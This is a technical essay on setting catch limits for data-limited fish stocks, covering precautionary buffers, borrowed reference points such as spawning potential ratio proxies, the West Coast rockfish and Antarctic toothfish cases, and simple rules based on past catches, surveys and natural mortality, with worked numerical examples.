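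The Pacific council does it differently, according to the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems*, which describes the rules as they stood in 2019. It caps the accepted chance at 45%, and its scientists recommend a σ for each stock, typically a larger one where data are poorer. Its plan also allows a σ of two times the value for well-assessed stocks when data are moderate and four times when they are very limited, or a flat cut of 25% or 50%. If well-assessed stocks have a σ of 0.5, the multiplied values are the 1 and 2 in the table. At a 45% chance, they cut the catch by 12% and 22%, less than half as much as the flat cuts. The plan's numbers don't come from a formal analysis, and as of 2019 the council had never used the flat cuts.

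Under the Gulf of Mexico council's rule for some unassessed stocks, by contrast, more variable landings lead to a larger permitted catch. The rule sets the overfishing limit at the average of recent landings plus two standard deviations, and by default the permitted catch at the average plus one. If landings average 100 tonnes, the default permitted catch is 120 tonnes when the standard deviation is 20, and 140 tonnes when it is 40. The council restricts the rule to cases where experts think that landings are small compared with the stock, that they show no trend, or that somewhat higher landings would do no harm. Where experts suspect that landings are too high, the default permitted catch is 75% of the average. Expert opinion therefore largely replaces σ in deciding how much caution to apply to these stocks.

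### Equal risk for well-known and poorly known stocks

The exponential formula keeps the chance of overfishing constant, but not how severe the overfishing could be. At an accepted chance of 40%, the probability that the permitted catch is more than double the true limit is about 5% when σ is 0.5, 17% when σ is 1 and 27% when σ is 2. A data-poor stock can therefore have the same risk of overfishing as a well-studied one but a much higher risk of collapse.

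Some scientists argue that managers should equalise the risk to the stock itself. *Developing risk equivalent data-rich and data-limited harvest strategies*, by Fulton, Punt and colleagues, defines risk equivalency as an equal probability, whatever the data or assessment method, that a stock falls below its limit or is not kept at its target. Australian government policy explicitly aims for this, but when the paper appeared, the only Australian fishery that had explicitly tried it was the Southern and Eastern Scalefish and Shark Fishery, which used partly arbitrary buffers for each tier.

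Simulation tests suggest that ICES's categories did not achieve equal risk at first. In tests with 29 simulated stocks, reported by Fischer (2021) in *Consideration of risk limits for fisheries management with limited data*, ICES's older rule for category 3, which adjusts the catch to the trend in a survey, did not keep the risk low enough. A newer rule that also uses the lengths of the fish did so only after tuning, and with smaller catches. *Application of explicit precautionary principles in data-limited fisheries management* (2021) describes the tuning, in which a computer search adjusts the rule using an objective that limits the risk of the stock falling below a limit reference point. *Adapting Simple Index-Based Catch Rules for Data-Limited Stocks* tested the older rule on simulated short-lived stocks resembling anchovy, sprat and sardine, with a limit of 20% of unfished biomass, and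 it failed there too.

A single buffer for a whole class is therefore unlikely to give every stock in it the same risk. Mildenberger, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management*, simulated buffers combined with different biomass reference points. They found that the trade-off between risk and yield depended strongly on the harvest control rule, the species' biology and the amount of scientific uncertainty. Some combinations gave a better trade-off than others, so a badly chosen buffer can reduce catch unnecessarily.

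Kell, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Data and Capacity-Limited Stock Assessment*, tried to reduce the uncertainty itself. They simulated stocks based on assessments of 82 well-studied stocks in the Northeast Atlantic, so they knew the true state of each one. They then tested how well a simple biomass model separated stocks above their MSY reference points from those below when given different combinations of catches, abundance indices and length-based indicators of fishing pressure. Adding the length-based indicators improved the results substantially, particularly when they came from periods of heavy fishing.

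This test of diagnosis does not show that managers who used the method would expose all stocks to equal risk over the following decades, because that also depends on how the catch changes in response to the diagnosis. The simulated stocks come from one of the best-monitored seas in the world, and tropical fisheries may differ in ways that matter for the model.

### Who pays for the buffer

Kell and colleagues say that management should not penalise data-limited fisheries with undue precaution and lost catch. The concern is largely about poorer countries and small-scale fishers. Unassessed stocks often support artisanal fishing, according to *Adapting Simple Index-Based Catch Rules for Data-Limited Stocks*, and many governments can't pay for surveys. On this view, a buffer based on missing data unfairly reduces a fishery's catch because its government is poor, even if local fishers manage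 the stock well.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies sustainable fisheries, accepts part of this argument. Its *Risk-Based Framework* gives well-managed fisheries with little data another way to qualify, using workshops with people involved in the fishery and whatever data exist. The framework is meant to include traditional small-scale fisheries and those in the Global South. The complaint also comes from richer countries. The NFFO, a UK fishermen's federation, objected in *The Precautionary Approach and Fisheries Policy* to the European Commission's practice of cutting quotas by 25% for stocks without a full assessment. It agreed that missing data were a problem but wanted economic and social effects weighed as well.

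Over the long run, a buffer may reduce the catch by less than the first cut suggests, because the stock grows. On the Schaefer curve, fishing at 60% of F<sub>MSY</sub> still yields 84% of the maximum. But the permitted catch rises only if somebody measures the growth and raises the overfishing limit to match. If the limit is based on past landings, it does not change, and a 40% buffer keeps the permitted catch 40% below it every year. So fisheries on the stocks with the poorest data may face the largest cuts and have the least chance of recovering the lost catch.

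The usual defence of buffers is that they reward data collection, because lower uncertainty permits a larger catch. Kell and colleagues make this argument too. In the table, halving σ from 2 to 1 at a 40% chance raises the permitted catch by 174 tonnes. If fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, that is worth about $350,000 a year, which may not pay for a regular research survey. For a stock 100 times as large, it is worth $35 million. The incentive is therefore strong for large, valuable stocks, which scientists already tend to assess first, and weak for the small stocks that most lack data.

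Those who bear the cut may also be unable to respond to it. A village fleet can't commission a survey, and if its government pays for one, the benefit goes to whoever holds the fishing rights. A large company with a secure share of the quota is much better placed to commission a survey and benefit from it. A survey that halves σ might also halve the estimated overfishing limit, so fishers who suspect this have a reason to prefer the buffer. Low-quality or redundant data may even increase uncertainty, as Kell and colleagues note.

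There appear to be no published estimates of how much these buffers cost fishers in poorer countries, or of how often a buffer has led a government to start a survey it would not otherwise have run. The loss to fishers is easier to establish, because any binding cut reduces the catch at once. Buffers lead to better data only if someone is able and willing to pay for it, so this defence of them is weakest in poorer countries, where the objection to them is also strongest.

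## Reference points borrowed from better-known stocks

The buffers in the previous section reduce an already estimated limit. When a stock's own data aren't good enough to estimate a limit, Annex II suggests taking one from similar, better-known stocks. Fisheries scientists do this routinely, though they usually speak of proxies or priors rather than analogy.

The reasoning is that the amount of fishing a stock can withstand depends on how fast its fish grow, when they mature and how long they live. Scientists can learn this from samples of landed fish, without knowing how many fish are left in the sea. They can then apply the fishing rate that has suited well-studied stocks with similar traits to the stock they know little about.

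Each step can fail. Two species with similar life histories may differ in productivity, and a sample can give the wrong lifespan. The well-studied stocks may also be unusual, since people had reasons for choosing to study them.

### The spawning potential ratio

The most widely borrowed reference point is a level of the spawning potential ratio (SPR), which is the spawning expected from an average young fish under fishing, as a percentage of what would be expected without fishing. F<sub>40%</sub> is the fishing rate that leaves an SPR of 40%. Methot and colleagues counted more than 140 US stocks for which a rate set this way is used in place of F<sub>MSY</sub>.

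Take a fish with a natural mortality (M) of 0.2 that boats begin to catch at the age when it matures, and that stops growing at that age. It spawns the same amount each year, so its lifetime spawning depends only on how long it survives as an adult. At a constant death rate, the average survival is one divided by the rate. That is 1/M, or five years, without fishing and 1/(M + F) with it. Dividing the second by the first gives:

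SPR = M / (M + F)

The fishing rate for a chosen ratio is then F = M × (1 − SPR) / SPR. The share of fish caught in a year is the share that die, 1 − e<sup>−(M+F)</sup>, times the share of those deaths that fishing causes, F/(M + F).

| SPR | Fishing rate (F) | Average adult life (years) | Catch in a year from 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.47 | 1.5 | 341 tonnes |
| 40% | 0.30 | 2.0 | 236 tonnes |
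| 50% | 0.20 | 2.5 | 165 tonnes |

Real calculations add up the spawning at each age. Most fish keep growing after they mature, and larger fish produce more eggs, so fishing usually reduces a stock's spawning by more than the simple formula shows.

The formula needs no count of the fish or record of past recruitment, but it does need M, which is often a guess. If scientists assume 0.2 and the true value is 0.1, the rate they call F<sub>40%</sub> actually leaves a ratio of 25%. They can easily overestimate M for a heavily fished stock, because a sample contains few old fish and the species looks shorter-lived than it is. The ratio also depends on the age at which boats start catching the fish. If they start two years before the fish mature, fishing at 0.30 removes 45% of those that would have reached maturity, and the ratio falls from 40% to 22%.

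The ratio also gives managers only a rate, which they can't convert to tonnes without a biomass estimate. The earlier edition of the US guidance, *Technical Guidance On the Use of Precautionary Approaches* (Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues, 1998), therefore recommended these proxies for "data-moderate" stocks, which have reliable estimates of current size and life history but not of MSY. For stocks with less information, it offered multipliers of past catches.

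### Choosing the percentage

Scientists can calculate from a stock's own biology what ratio a given rate of fishing will leave. Whether 30% or 50% is enough depends on how well the stock reproduces when spawners are few, and where that is unknown, they borrow the percentage from better-known stocks. Gabriel and Mace's *A Review of Biological Reference Points* tabulates the main methods by the data they need, and notes that ratio-based points contain no relationship between spawners and recruits "except by analogy".

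The example fish shows how much depends on the choice. Assume that recruitment follows the Beverton–Holt curve, which most assessments use and on which recruitment rises with spawning biomass and then levels off. Under steady fishing the stock settles at the size where the spawners produce just enough recruits to replace themselves. As a share of unfished spawning biomass, that size is:

(4h × SPR − (1 − h)) / (5h − 1)

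Here h is steepness, which measures how well a small stock reproduces. If the result is zero or negative, the stock dies out. Multiplying the biomass by F gives the long-run catch, and the table compares that catch with the maximum.

| Steepness | Ratio that gives MSY | Result at SPR 30% | Result at SPR 40% | Result at SPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 99% of MSY, biomass 25% of unfished | 90% of MSY, biomass 36% | 78% of MSY, biomass 47% |
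| 0.6 | 41% | 89% of MSY, biomass 16% | 100% of MSY, biomass 28% | 95% of MSY, biomass 40% |
| 0.4 | 61% | The stock dies out | 25% of MSY, biomass 4% | 83% of MSY, biomass 20% |

Managers who don't know the steepness can choose the ratio whose worst result is least bad. If steepness is between 0.6 and 0.8, a ratio of 40% always yields at least 90% of MSY. If steepness might be as low as 0.4, the same ratio could leave the stock at 4% of its unfished size, while a ratio of 50% yields at least 78% of MSY across the whole range. The choice of ratio therefore depends on the range of steepness managers consider possible, and it can change even when they have learned nothing new about the stock.

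William Clark's 1991 use of this kind of reasoning became one of the most cited justifications for the proxies. According to Methot and colleagues, he simulated a wide range of life histories and recruitment curves typical of groundfish, which live near the seabed, and found that a ratio of 35% would usually give a "pretty good" yield, meaning about 75% of MSY. Others had proposed 20% or 30%. In 1993 Clark accounted for runs of good and bad recruitment years and raised his default to 40% to keep stocks from dropping below 20% of their unfished biomass.

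Restrepo and colleagues then graded the US defaults by resilience, meaning how well a stock keeps up its recruitment under fishing:

- 30% for stocks believed to have relatively high resilience
- 35% for average resilience
- 40% for low to moderate resilience
- 50–60% for stocks with very low productivity, such as rockfish and most sharks and rays

Someone has to judge which class each stock belongs in, usually by comparing it with its relatives. Gabriel and Mace, who also helped write the 1998 guidance, recommended the same three defaults between 30% and 40% in their own review but gave no separate value for very unproductive stocks.

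Studies in the 2000s covered a wider range of steepness and life histories and arrived at ratios of 40–70%, depending on the species. In 2002 Clark found that F<sub>40%</sub> would leave even the more resilient stocks at only 20–30% of their unfished biomass, and that leaving 40–50% would take a ratio of 50–60%. The ratios rose partly because the aims changed. The early studies were mostly about how to protect recruitment and get a good catch, with little concern for how many fish were left. A 1996 US law then required managers to rebuild overfished stocks to the level that produces MSY, so scientists also had to judge ratios by the biomass they would leave. A borrowed value can therefore go out of date because managers' aims change, even if nobody has learned more about the fish.

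Current US plans use ratios from 20% to 60%, with most between 30% and 50%. Many of these values are more than 20 years old.

### West Coast rockfish

The Pacific Fishery Management Council plans the groundfish fisheries off Washington, Oregon and California. In the 1990s, its default fishing rates were F<sub>40%</sub> for rockfish and F<sub>35%</sub> for other groundfish. Many rockfish species mature late and can live for decades, so they differ from the fish for which most people consider 35% or 40% cautious.

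Evidence against the rockfish rate had built up by 1998. Alec MacCall, who worked on West Coast stocks, told Restrepo and colleagues that recent analyses showed a need for ratios of 50–60%. They cited this when they warned that rockfish might not have the moderate resilience that earlier work had assumed.

An assessment of cowcod, one of the largest West Coast rockfish, found that spawning biomass off southern California had fallen to between 4% and 11% of its unfished size (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2000). The council's plan treats a stock as overfished below 25%. In November 1999 the council adopted measures to cut landings to less than 5 tonnes in 2000, and the federal government declared the stock overfished on 1 January 2000.

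In March 2000 the council's scientific committee held a workshop in Seattle to review the default rates, and Clark revisited his 35% rate there after ten years. The review panel recommended 50% for rockfish and the closely related thornyheads, 40% for hake and flatfish, and 45% for other groundfish. The council's technical team agreed, calling the old rates "too aggressive" in its *Groundfish Management Team Comments on Groundfish Harvest Rate Policy* (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2000).

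For the simple fish above, going from F<sub>40%</sub> to F<sub>50%</sub> cuts the fishing rate by a third, whatever the fish's natural mortality. The panel expected the change to cause hardship in the industry and suggested that the council consider whether it could legally phase in the new rates. It also warned that even 50% was a middle estimate for a mixed group, so some species would probably still be overexploited.

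The 2001 catch limits were still based on default rates used in place of F<sub>MSY</sub>, according to the federal notice *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions*. The rockfish default has since risen to 50%, while the ratio for most Pacific coast flatfish has fallen to 30%, below both the old default and the panel's recommendation.

By then several stocks needed rebuilding. In *Fisheries Off West Coast States and in the Western Pacific*, the National Marine Fisheries Service adopted plans for lingcod, canary rockfish, darkblotched rockfish and Pacific ocean perch. In 2004 it proposed plans for bocaccio, cowcod, widow rockfish and yelloweye rockfish, so seven of the eight stocks with adopted or proposed plans were rockfish.

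The default rate probably wasn't the only cause. A long-lived stock takes many years to fall to a tenth of its unfished size, so some of the decline probably predates the default. Catches can also exceed what managers intend, and young rockfish survive much better in some periods than in others. Still, the table above shows that fishing exactly at the default rate of F<sub>40%</sub> could shrink a stock with low steepness to 4% of its unfished size.

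The analogy failed because the comparison group was too broad, and a rate that suited typical groundfish was too high for slow-growing rockfish. Scientists corrected it partly by pooling data on rockfish stocks, as Martin Dorn had done in several papers for the workshops. The new default was still an analogy, but with closer relatives, and it would still be too high for some rockfish. If the simple fish had a steepness of 0.4, fishing at F<sub>50%</sub> would leave the stock at 20% of its unfished size. It would then count as overfished under the council's 25% rule, although nobody had ever fished it above the permitted rate.

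### How alike two stocks have to be

The rockfish case supports the premise that productivity follows life history, because the long-lived fish did prove less productive. Research on many species also broadly supports it. A 2020 study by Thorson, cited by Methot and colleagues, found that steepness varies predictably with life history and taxonomic order. Typical values were about 0.63 to 0.76, which correspond to ratios of about 38% to 28% for the simple fish. These ratios are close to the old defaults, so the defaults seem reasonable for a typical stock.

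Borrowing works poorly for stocks that aren't typical, and a stock's broad group is a poor guide to whether it is typical. In Methot and colleagues' list of US reference points, steepness is 0.3 for sandbar shark and 0.86 for blue shark in the North Atlantic. If both were like the simple fish, the best ratios would be 76% for sandbar shark and 20% for blue shark. Values differ even within a species, as the list has 0.67 for blue shark in the North Pacific. Analysts chose these values rather than measuring them, so some of the difference may come from the analysts.

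Pacific ocean perch, a rockfish, has a proxy of 35% in Alaska and 50% off the West Coast. For the simple fish, the Alaskan limit would allow a fishing rate nearly twice as high. Alaskan managers reduce the gap by setting permitted catches at a more cautious 40%, and the northern stocks may be more productive. But US fishery plans commonly apply one ratio to all their stocks, and Methot and colleagues did not examine the reasons for each plan's value. Some of these values may depend as much on where a stock is managed as on the biology of its fish.

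Productivity also changes over time. Methot and colleagues cite several studies in which abrupt shifts between periods of good and poor recruitment are often the most prominent feature of a stock's record. Ocean conditions can alter the survival of eggs and larvae while growth and maturity stay much the same, so a comparison based on life history would miss the change. A comparison stock whose data come mostly from good years would make the stocks compared with it look productive too.

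### Borrowing an abundance for Antarctic toothfish

SPR proxies borrow a rate, but scientists in the Southern Ocean have borrowed the number of fish. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which manages fishing there, has to set catch limits for toothfish, large predators that boats catch on longlines near the seabed. In some areas, sea ice and short seasons leave scientists with little data besides catch rates. The Ross Sea is much better known because it has a regular fishery and enough data, including recaptures of tagged fish, for a full assessment.

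The method assumes that if a hook catches half as much fish in one place as in another, there are half as many fish per square kilometre. Scientists then multiply by the area of seabed at depths where toothfish live:

biomass = reference biomass × (catch rate ÷ reference catch rate) × (seabed area ÷ reference seabed area)

Suppose a reference ground has 70,000 tonnes of toothfish on 100,000 square kilometres, and boats there catch 0.2 kilograms per hook. A poorly known ground has 20,000 square kilometres of suitable seabed and a catch rate of 0.1 kilograms per hook. Multiplying 70,000 tonnes by the ratio of the catch rates (0.5) and the ratio of the areas (0.2) gives an estimate of 7,000 tonnes. If managers allow a catch of 4% of that, boats may take 280 tonnes.

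This is a more literal analogy than a spawning ratio, and it doesn't require knowing steepness. But it assumes a hook is equally effective at catching toothfish in both places, and bait, soak time, crew skill and the presence of other species all affect catch rates. Where ice covers part of the ground, boats fish where they can and return to the spots where they did well. If the average density over the whole seabed is only half that in the fished spots, the true biomass is 3,500 tonnes and the same 280 tonnes is 8% of it.

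The errors also multiply. Suppose the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale (σ) is 0.2 for the reference biomass, 0.2 for the area, 0.4 for the ratio of catch rates and 0.5 for the difference in how well hooks work. If these errors are independent, their squares add up to 0.49, so σ for the estimate is 0.7. The true biomass could then easily be half or double the estimate.

Catch rates are also a weak basis for tracking the stock afterwards. Restrepo and colleagues noted that they generally tend to understate declines, partly because less efficient boats leave the fishery, which raises the average catch rate. Toothfish boats tag and release some of their catch, and recaptures can eventually give a local estimate that doesn't depend on the Ross Sea. Until then, an error in the Ross Sea assessment carries over into the estimate for every ground that borrows from it.

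### Priors from tunas and from all fishes

An assessment model can also borrow from better-known stocks without fixing a value, by using them to set a prior. A prior describes which values of a quantity are likely before the stock's own data are considered. The model then combines the prior with the data, weighting each by its precision.

Suppose that well-studied tunas suggest a growth rate, r, of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, and that a poorly studied tuna's own short record suggests 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. Each estimate is weighted by one divided by the square of its standard error, so the borrowed value gets a weight of 100 and the stock's own gets 25. The combined estimate is 0.36. In the Schaefer model F<sub>MSY</sub> is half of r, so the limit is 0.18. If a longer record later gives 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05, its weight rises to 400, the combined estimate falls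 to 0.24 and the limit falls to 0.12.

Priors therefore fit the Annex II idea of a provisional value unusually well. As the stock's own data become more informative, the calculation gives the borrowed value less weight, and nobody has to decide to revise it. But more years of data from a stock that hardly changes will leave the estimate close to the prior.

A prior can come from a few close relatives or from a large database. FishLife, a tool based on Thorson's work, uses life history and classification to predict quantities such as growth rate and steepness for fish species worldwide. Methot and colleagues list it as a source for models of stocks whose catches and indices show little contrast. They say analysts already widely use steepness priors from such studies for tunas, billfish, and stocks off the West Coast, the Southeast and the Pacific Islands.

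Broad priors share the weakness of the old rockfish default. According to Methot and colleagues, a prior may be biased if it comes from a species with a very different life history. They add that a strong prior keeps estimates consistent from one assessment to the next but can keep a stock's estimate near the wrong value, while a weak one lets noisy data produce implausible results.

At the extreme, analysts fix steepness at a single number. Methot and colleagues counted 35 US stocks with a fixed steepness and only 14 for which a model estimated it. Five tuna stocks, from three species in the Atlantic and the Pacific, all have steepness fixed at 0.8, which suggests that the value is more a convention than a separate finding for each stock. Fixing steepness is much the same as choosing a spawning ratio, since 0.8 implies 25% for the simple fish, but the choice is harder to see. The results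 also look more precise than they are, because a guess enters the model as a known value.

### Are the better-known stocks a fair sample?

Neubauer and colleagues found that scientists tend to assess large and valuable stocks first. A stock that has supported large landings for decades is likely to be productive, since an unproductive one would have shrunk before anyone thought it worth assessing. If assessed stocks are more productive than others, values borrowed from them will tend to be too high for unassessed stocks.

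The bias may be smaller than this suggests, because other influences on which stocks get assessed push in the opposite direction. Larger-bodied species also get assessed sooner, and large fish are often slow to mature. Managers sometimes order an assessment because they are worried about a stock. It is hard to say which influence is strongest without good estimates of productivity for stocks that nobody has assessed. Assessing a random sample of neglected stocks and comparing them with those already assessed would help, but it would be expensive.

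The assessments can also mislead, because steepness is hard to estimate. According to Methot and colleagues, an estimate near 1, which would mean that recruitment hardly depends on the number of spawners, mostly reflects limited data. If an analyst put such estimates into a database at face value, the comparison stocks would look more resilient than they are.

The reasoning can also become circular. In many assessments, the model pulls each year's recruitment towards the curve that the analyst assumed. If the analyst fixed steepness at 0.8, the estimates of spawners and recruits will look somewhat like those of a stock with that steepness. A later study that gathers such estimates from many assessments will find a typical steepness near 0.8, and analysts may then cite it as a reason for using 0.8. Methot and colleagues advise against estimating global steepness relationships from assessment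 outputs because of this kind of bias, but they describe it as a risk and give no figure for its size in practice.

Analysts can avoid some of this by leaving out stocks whose steepness was fixed rather than estimated, or by going back to the original survey and age data. They can also compare a stock with a few close relatives in the same waters, although an average from a small group is less certain. Methot and colleagues recommend choosing the ratio for a group of species through simulation tests designed around their biology and the nature of the fishery. Designing those tests takes more knowledge than analysts have of the least-known stocks.

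Where the similarity is doubtful, a high ratio is safer, because setting the ratio too low does more harm than setting it too high. In the table for the simple fish, choosing 50% for a stock that only needed 25% gives up 22% of the maximum catch, and managers can recover that loss by raising the rate later. Choosing 30% for a stock that needed 61% ends the fishery. A State that borrows a value under Annex II could reasonably take it from the least productive of the plausible comparison stocks, and let fishers use data from the stock itself to argue for one that allows more fishing.

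## Rules of thumb from past catches, surveys and natural mortality

Borrowing a reference point requires a plausibly similar stock and, for a limit in tonnes, some estimate of how many fish there are. Many fisheries have neither, so their managers apply simple arithmetic to whatever has been recorded, usually landings and sometimes a survey or a rough value for natural mortality (M). This is common even in rich countries. In *Improving the Science and Management of Data-Limited Fisheries*, Newman, Carruthers and colleagues (2014) counted 504 scientific ceilings on catches in US federal fisheries in 2014. Full assessments supplied 30% of them, while 59% came from methods that do not track the stock's condition.

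### Multiples of a past catch

The US default from 1998 starts with the average catch from a period when nothing suggested that the stock was declining. Restrepo and colleagues multiply this average by a factor that depends on the stock's present condition. For an average of 1,000 tonnes, the results are:

| Judged condition of the stock | Limit factor | Limit (tonnes) | Target factor | Target (tonnes) |
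|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above B<sub>MSY</sub> | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 750 |
| Below B<sub>MSY</sub> but not overfished | 0.67 | 670 | 0.50 | 500 |
| Overfished | 0.33 | 330 | 0.25 | 250 |

They chose the target factors and divided them by 0.75 to get the limits. This sets each target 25% below its limit, as they recommended for well-studied stocks.

The factor depends on the stock's condition, which nobody knows when catches are the only data. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested "informed judgement", for example through a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own.

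Misjudging a stock's status can lead to a catch limit that wipes it out. Suppose a stock is a tenth the size of the imaginary one in the first section, with an unfished biomass of 10,000 tonnes and a maximum sustainable yield of 1,000 tonnes a year. Past catches averaged 1,000 tonnes, and biomass is now 2,000 tonnes, which gives a surplus of 640 tonnes a year. If the experts recognise that the stock is overfished, they set the limit at 330 tonnes and it recovers. If they place it one class too high, the limit is 670 tonnes and it slowly shrinks. If they think it is healthy, the limit is 1,000 tonnes and the fish are gone within four years. Fishing at the target instead of the limit gives some protection, because the catch from a stock placed one class too high would be 500 tonnes a year and the stock would still grow.

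*Calculating Acceptable Biological Catch for Stocks That Have Reliable Catch Data Only* (Berkson, Barbieri and colleagues, 2011) reported that many US councils seemed to apply one factor whatever the stock's condition, and that nobody had investigated how well the 1998 factors performed. The North Pacific council used 75% of the average catch from 1978 to 1995, the Caribbean council 85% of an average from about 2000, and the New England council 100% for red crab, which showed no sign of depletion. The averaging periods ranged from one to 18 years, and some were more than 30 years in the past. The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, limited landings of white marlin to 33%, and of blue marlin to 50%, of their 1996 or 1999 level, whichever was greater, because it thought the records for those years were particularly reliable.

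Repeatedly setting the limit at the average catch can push catches down for no biological reason. Suppose catches vary around 1,000 tonnes with a standard deviation of 200, and managers set the limit at 1,000. Fleets stop at 1,000 tonnes in good years but still catch less in bad ones, so the average falls to about 920 tonnes. If managers then reset the limit to the average of recent catches, catches fall further. Berkson and colleagues suggest a higher limit for stocks that are not heavily fished, such as the catch exceeded in only one year in four.

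CCAMLR, the Antarctic commission, limits the catch of fish that boats take by accident without using those species' own catch history. It sets the bycatch limit as a share of the target species' quota, usually between 5% and 16%. Berkson and colleagues say that little information supports the initial choice of share, so the rule depends on later monitoring. The rule is meant for species thought to be fished well below their maximum yield.

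### Fishing rates tied to natural mortality

FAO's review paper derived its cap of a quarter of M from the old approximation that F<sub>MSY</sub> is close to M, but the same approximation has also produced less strict rules. Restrepo and colleagues reported that F = M was often considered a conservative estimate but was increasingly advocated as a target or limit, and that 0.8M or 0.75M had been suggested in several fisheries as the default limit for data-poor stocks. A later study, *A Mixed-Method Approach for Quantifying Illegal Fishing and Its Impact*, used 0.87M to estimate how much illegal netting the Hovsgol grayling, an endangered lake fish, could sustain.

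For the simple fish from the previous section, whose spawning potential ratio is M/(M + F), fishing at M leaves a ratio of 50% and fishing at 0.75M leaves 57%. Both are more cautious than the usual US defaults of 30–40%. If the fish has a steepness of 0.8, its F<sub>MSY</sub> is three times M, and either rule gives up a good deal of catch. If its steepness is 0.4, F<sub>MSY</sub> is only 0.64M, so even 0.75M is too high. M measures how fast fish die, which gives little information about how well a small stock reproduces. These rules are therefore least safe for stocks with low steepness, where an error also does the most harm.

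Managers still need a biomass to turn the rate into tonnes. Methot and colleagues describe one way to get it, which is to run a survey that estimates the actual number of fish rather than a trend. Divers count reef fish in the Pacific Islands, and trawl surveys elsewhere scale up the catch from the area of seabed the net swept. A single good survey is enough to set a catch limit. If it finds 2,000 tonnes of a fish with M = 0.2, the 0.75M rule allows a catch of 300 tonnes. If half the fish in the net's path escaped and the scientists assumed that none did, the true biomass is 4,000 tonnes and the limit should be 600.

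New Zealand uses M in the opposite direction. According to Berkson and colleagues, its rule for some stocks is

constant catch = c × average catch

where the average comes from a period of steady fishing and c falls as M rises:

| Natural mortality (M) | c | Catch if the average is 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05–0.15 | 0.9 | 900 |
| 0.16–0.25 | 0.8 | 800 |
| 0.26–0.35 | 0.7 | 700 |
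| Above 0.35 | 0.6 | 600 |

Under F = M, a short-lived fish may be caught at a higher rate, but the New Zealand rule gives it the largest cut. A stock with few age groups fluctuates more, and the same catch has to be safe in its bad years too. The rules don't contradict each other, because F = M sets a constant rate and the catch therefore falls when the stock does, provided somebody measures the stock. The New Zealand rule doesn't suit overfished stocks, whose past catches were too high.

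### Limits read from a survey

When a survey gives only a trend, managers can still set a biomass limit in survey units. They can use the lowest value the survey has recorded, which Methot and colleagues consider a possible proxy for the US overfished threshold. Or they can use a fixed fraction of the highest value, assuming the stock was in good condition then.

The right fraction depends on how heavily people had fished the stock before the survey began. In Methot and colleagues' simplified figures, the limit is a quarter of the early survey values if the stock was lightly fished, and half if it was already at B<sub>MSY</sub>. Applying the quarter rule to a stock that started at B<sub>MSY</sub> would let it fall to half the permitted minimum before anyone responded.

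Survey noise also distorts limits based on the highest or lowest value. If a stock never changes and each year's survey has an error (σ) of 0.3, the highest of 20 values will typically be about 1.75 times the true level, so a limit at 25% of the highest value would be about 44% of the typical one. This errs towards caution but leads to false alarms. Noise makes the lowest value too low. If managers update that value every year, a stock that falls below it sets a new record low and the limit never binds, so they need to set it in advance and keep it fixed. Methot and colleagues suggest averaging the survey over about three years to reduce the noise.

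They also describe a way to assess a stock when its condition at the start of the survey is unknown. Suppose the survey index is now 40% of its first value and the limit is 25% of unfished biomass. The stock is below the limit only if it began at less than 62.5% of its unfished size, because 40% of 62.5% is 25%. The experts then have to judge only whether the stock was already below 62.5% when the survey began, and old fishing records or fishers' memories may help.

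Since every crude indicator has its own weakness, Caddy (1998), in *A Short Review of Precautionary Reference Points and Some Proposals*, suggested combining several in a harvest control rule, each using a different criterion. He wrote the paper for a workshop on tuna in the western and central Pacific, where scientists often lacked the long series of fish-age data that North Atlantic reference points required. He presented the combinations as options to test by simulation and later in practical trials.

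How managers combine indicators matters as much as which ones they choose. For example, they might track catch rate, average length and the area where boats still find fish. Each indicator might give a false alarm 20% of the time when the stock is healthy and miss 30% of real declines.

| Managers act when | False alarms | Missed declines |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator crosses its limit | 20% | 30% |
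| Any of the three does | 49% | 3% |
| At least two of the three do | 10% | 22% |

Requiring two of the three improves on a single indicator in both respects. But these figures are valid only if the errors are independent, and in a poorly studied fishery all three indicators may come from the same boats. If the fleet moves to a new ground, all three could change even though the stock has not.

### Depletion-corrected average catch

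The multiples of past catch rest on the assumption that a steady catch was sustainable, which can be wrong for many years. Suppose boats begin fishing the stock of 10,000 tonnes and take 1,100 tonnes a year, 10% more than its maximum sustainable yield. After ten years, the catch record is flat, but only about 6,000 tonnes of fish are left. Of the 11,000 tonnes caught, about 4,000 came from running down the stock, and fishers can take those only once.

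Alec MacCall's depletion-corrected average catch (DCAC), published in 2009, removes this windfall from the average. Berkson and colleagues list its inputs as the catches, M, the ratio of F<sub>MSY</sub> to M, the ratio of B<sub>MSY</sub> to unfished biomass, and the change in the stock over the period. The formula follows from these in three steps:

1. If the stock fell by a share Δ of its unfished biomass B<sub>0</sub>, the windfall is Δ × B<sub>0</sub>.
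2. The yearly yield at B<sub>MSY</sub> is F<sub>MSY</sub> × B<sub>MSY</sub>, or c × M × b × B<sub>0</sub>, where c is F<sub>MSY</sub>/M and b is B<sub>MSY</sub>/B<sub>0</sub>.
3. Dividing the windfall by that yield cancels B<sub>0</sub> and shows how many years of sustainable fishing the windfall was worth.

Adding those years to the n years of actual fishing gives:

sustainable catch = total catch / (n + Δ / (b × c × M))

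For the example stock, with b = 0.5, c = 1 and M = 0.2, a Δ of 0.4 makes the windfall equal to four years of sustainable catch. The sustainable catch is 11,000 / 14, or about 790 tonnes a year. At 6,000 tonnes, the stock's surplus production is 960 tonnes a year, so the stock would grow under that catch of 790 tonnes.

The formula doesn't need the size of the stock, but it does need Δ, which usually comes from expert opinion. The estimated catch is not very sensitive to errors in Δ, falling from 917 tonnes to 688 as Δ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. MacCall's method takes a range of values for each uncertain quantity and produces a range of possible catches. For widow rockfish, a relatively well-studied stock, the middle estimate was 6,849 tonnes, against an MSY of 8,300 tonnes from other work. This fits Berkson and colleagues' description of the result as usually sustainable but not maximal.

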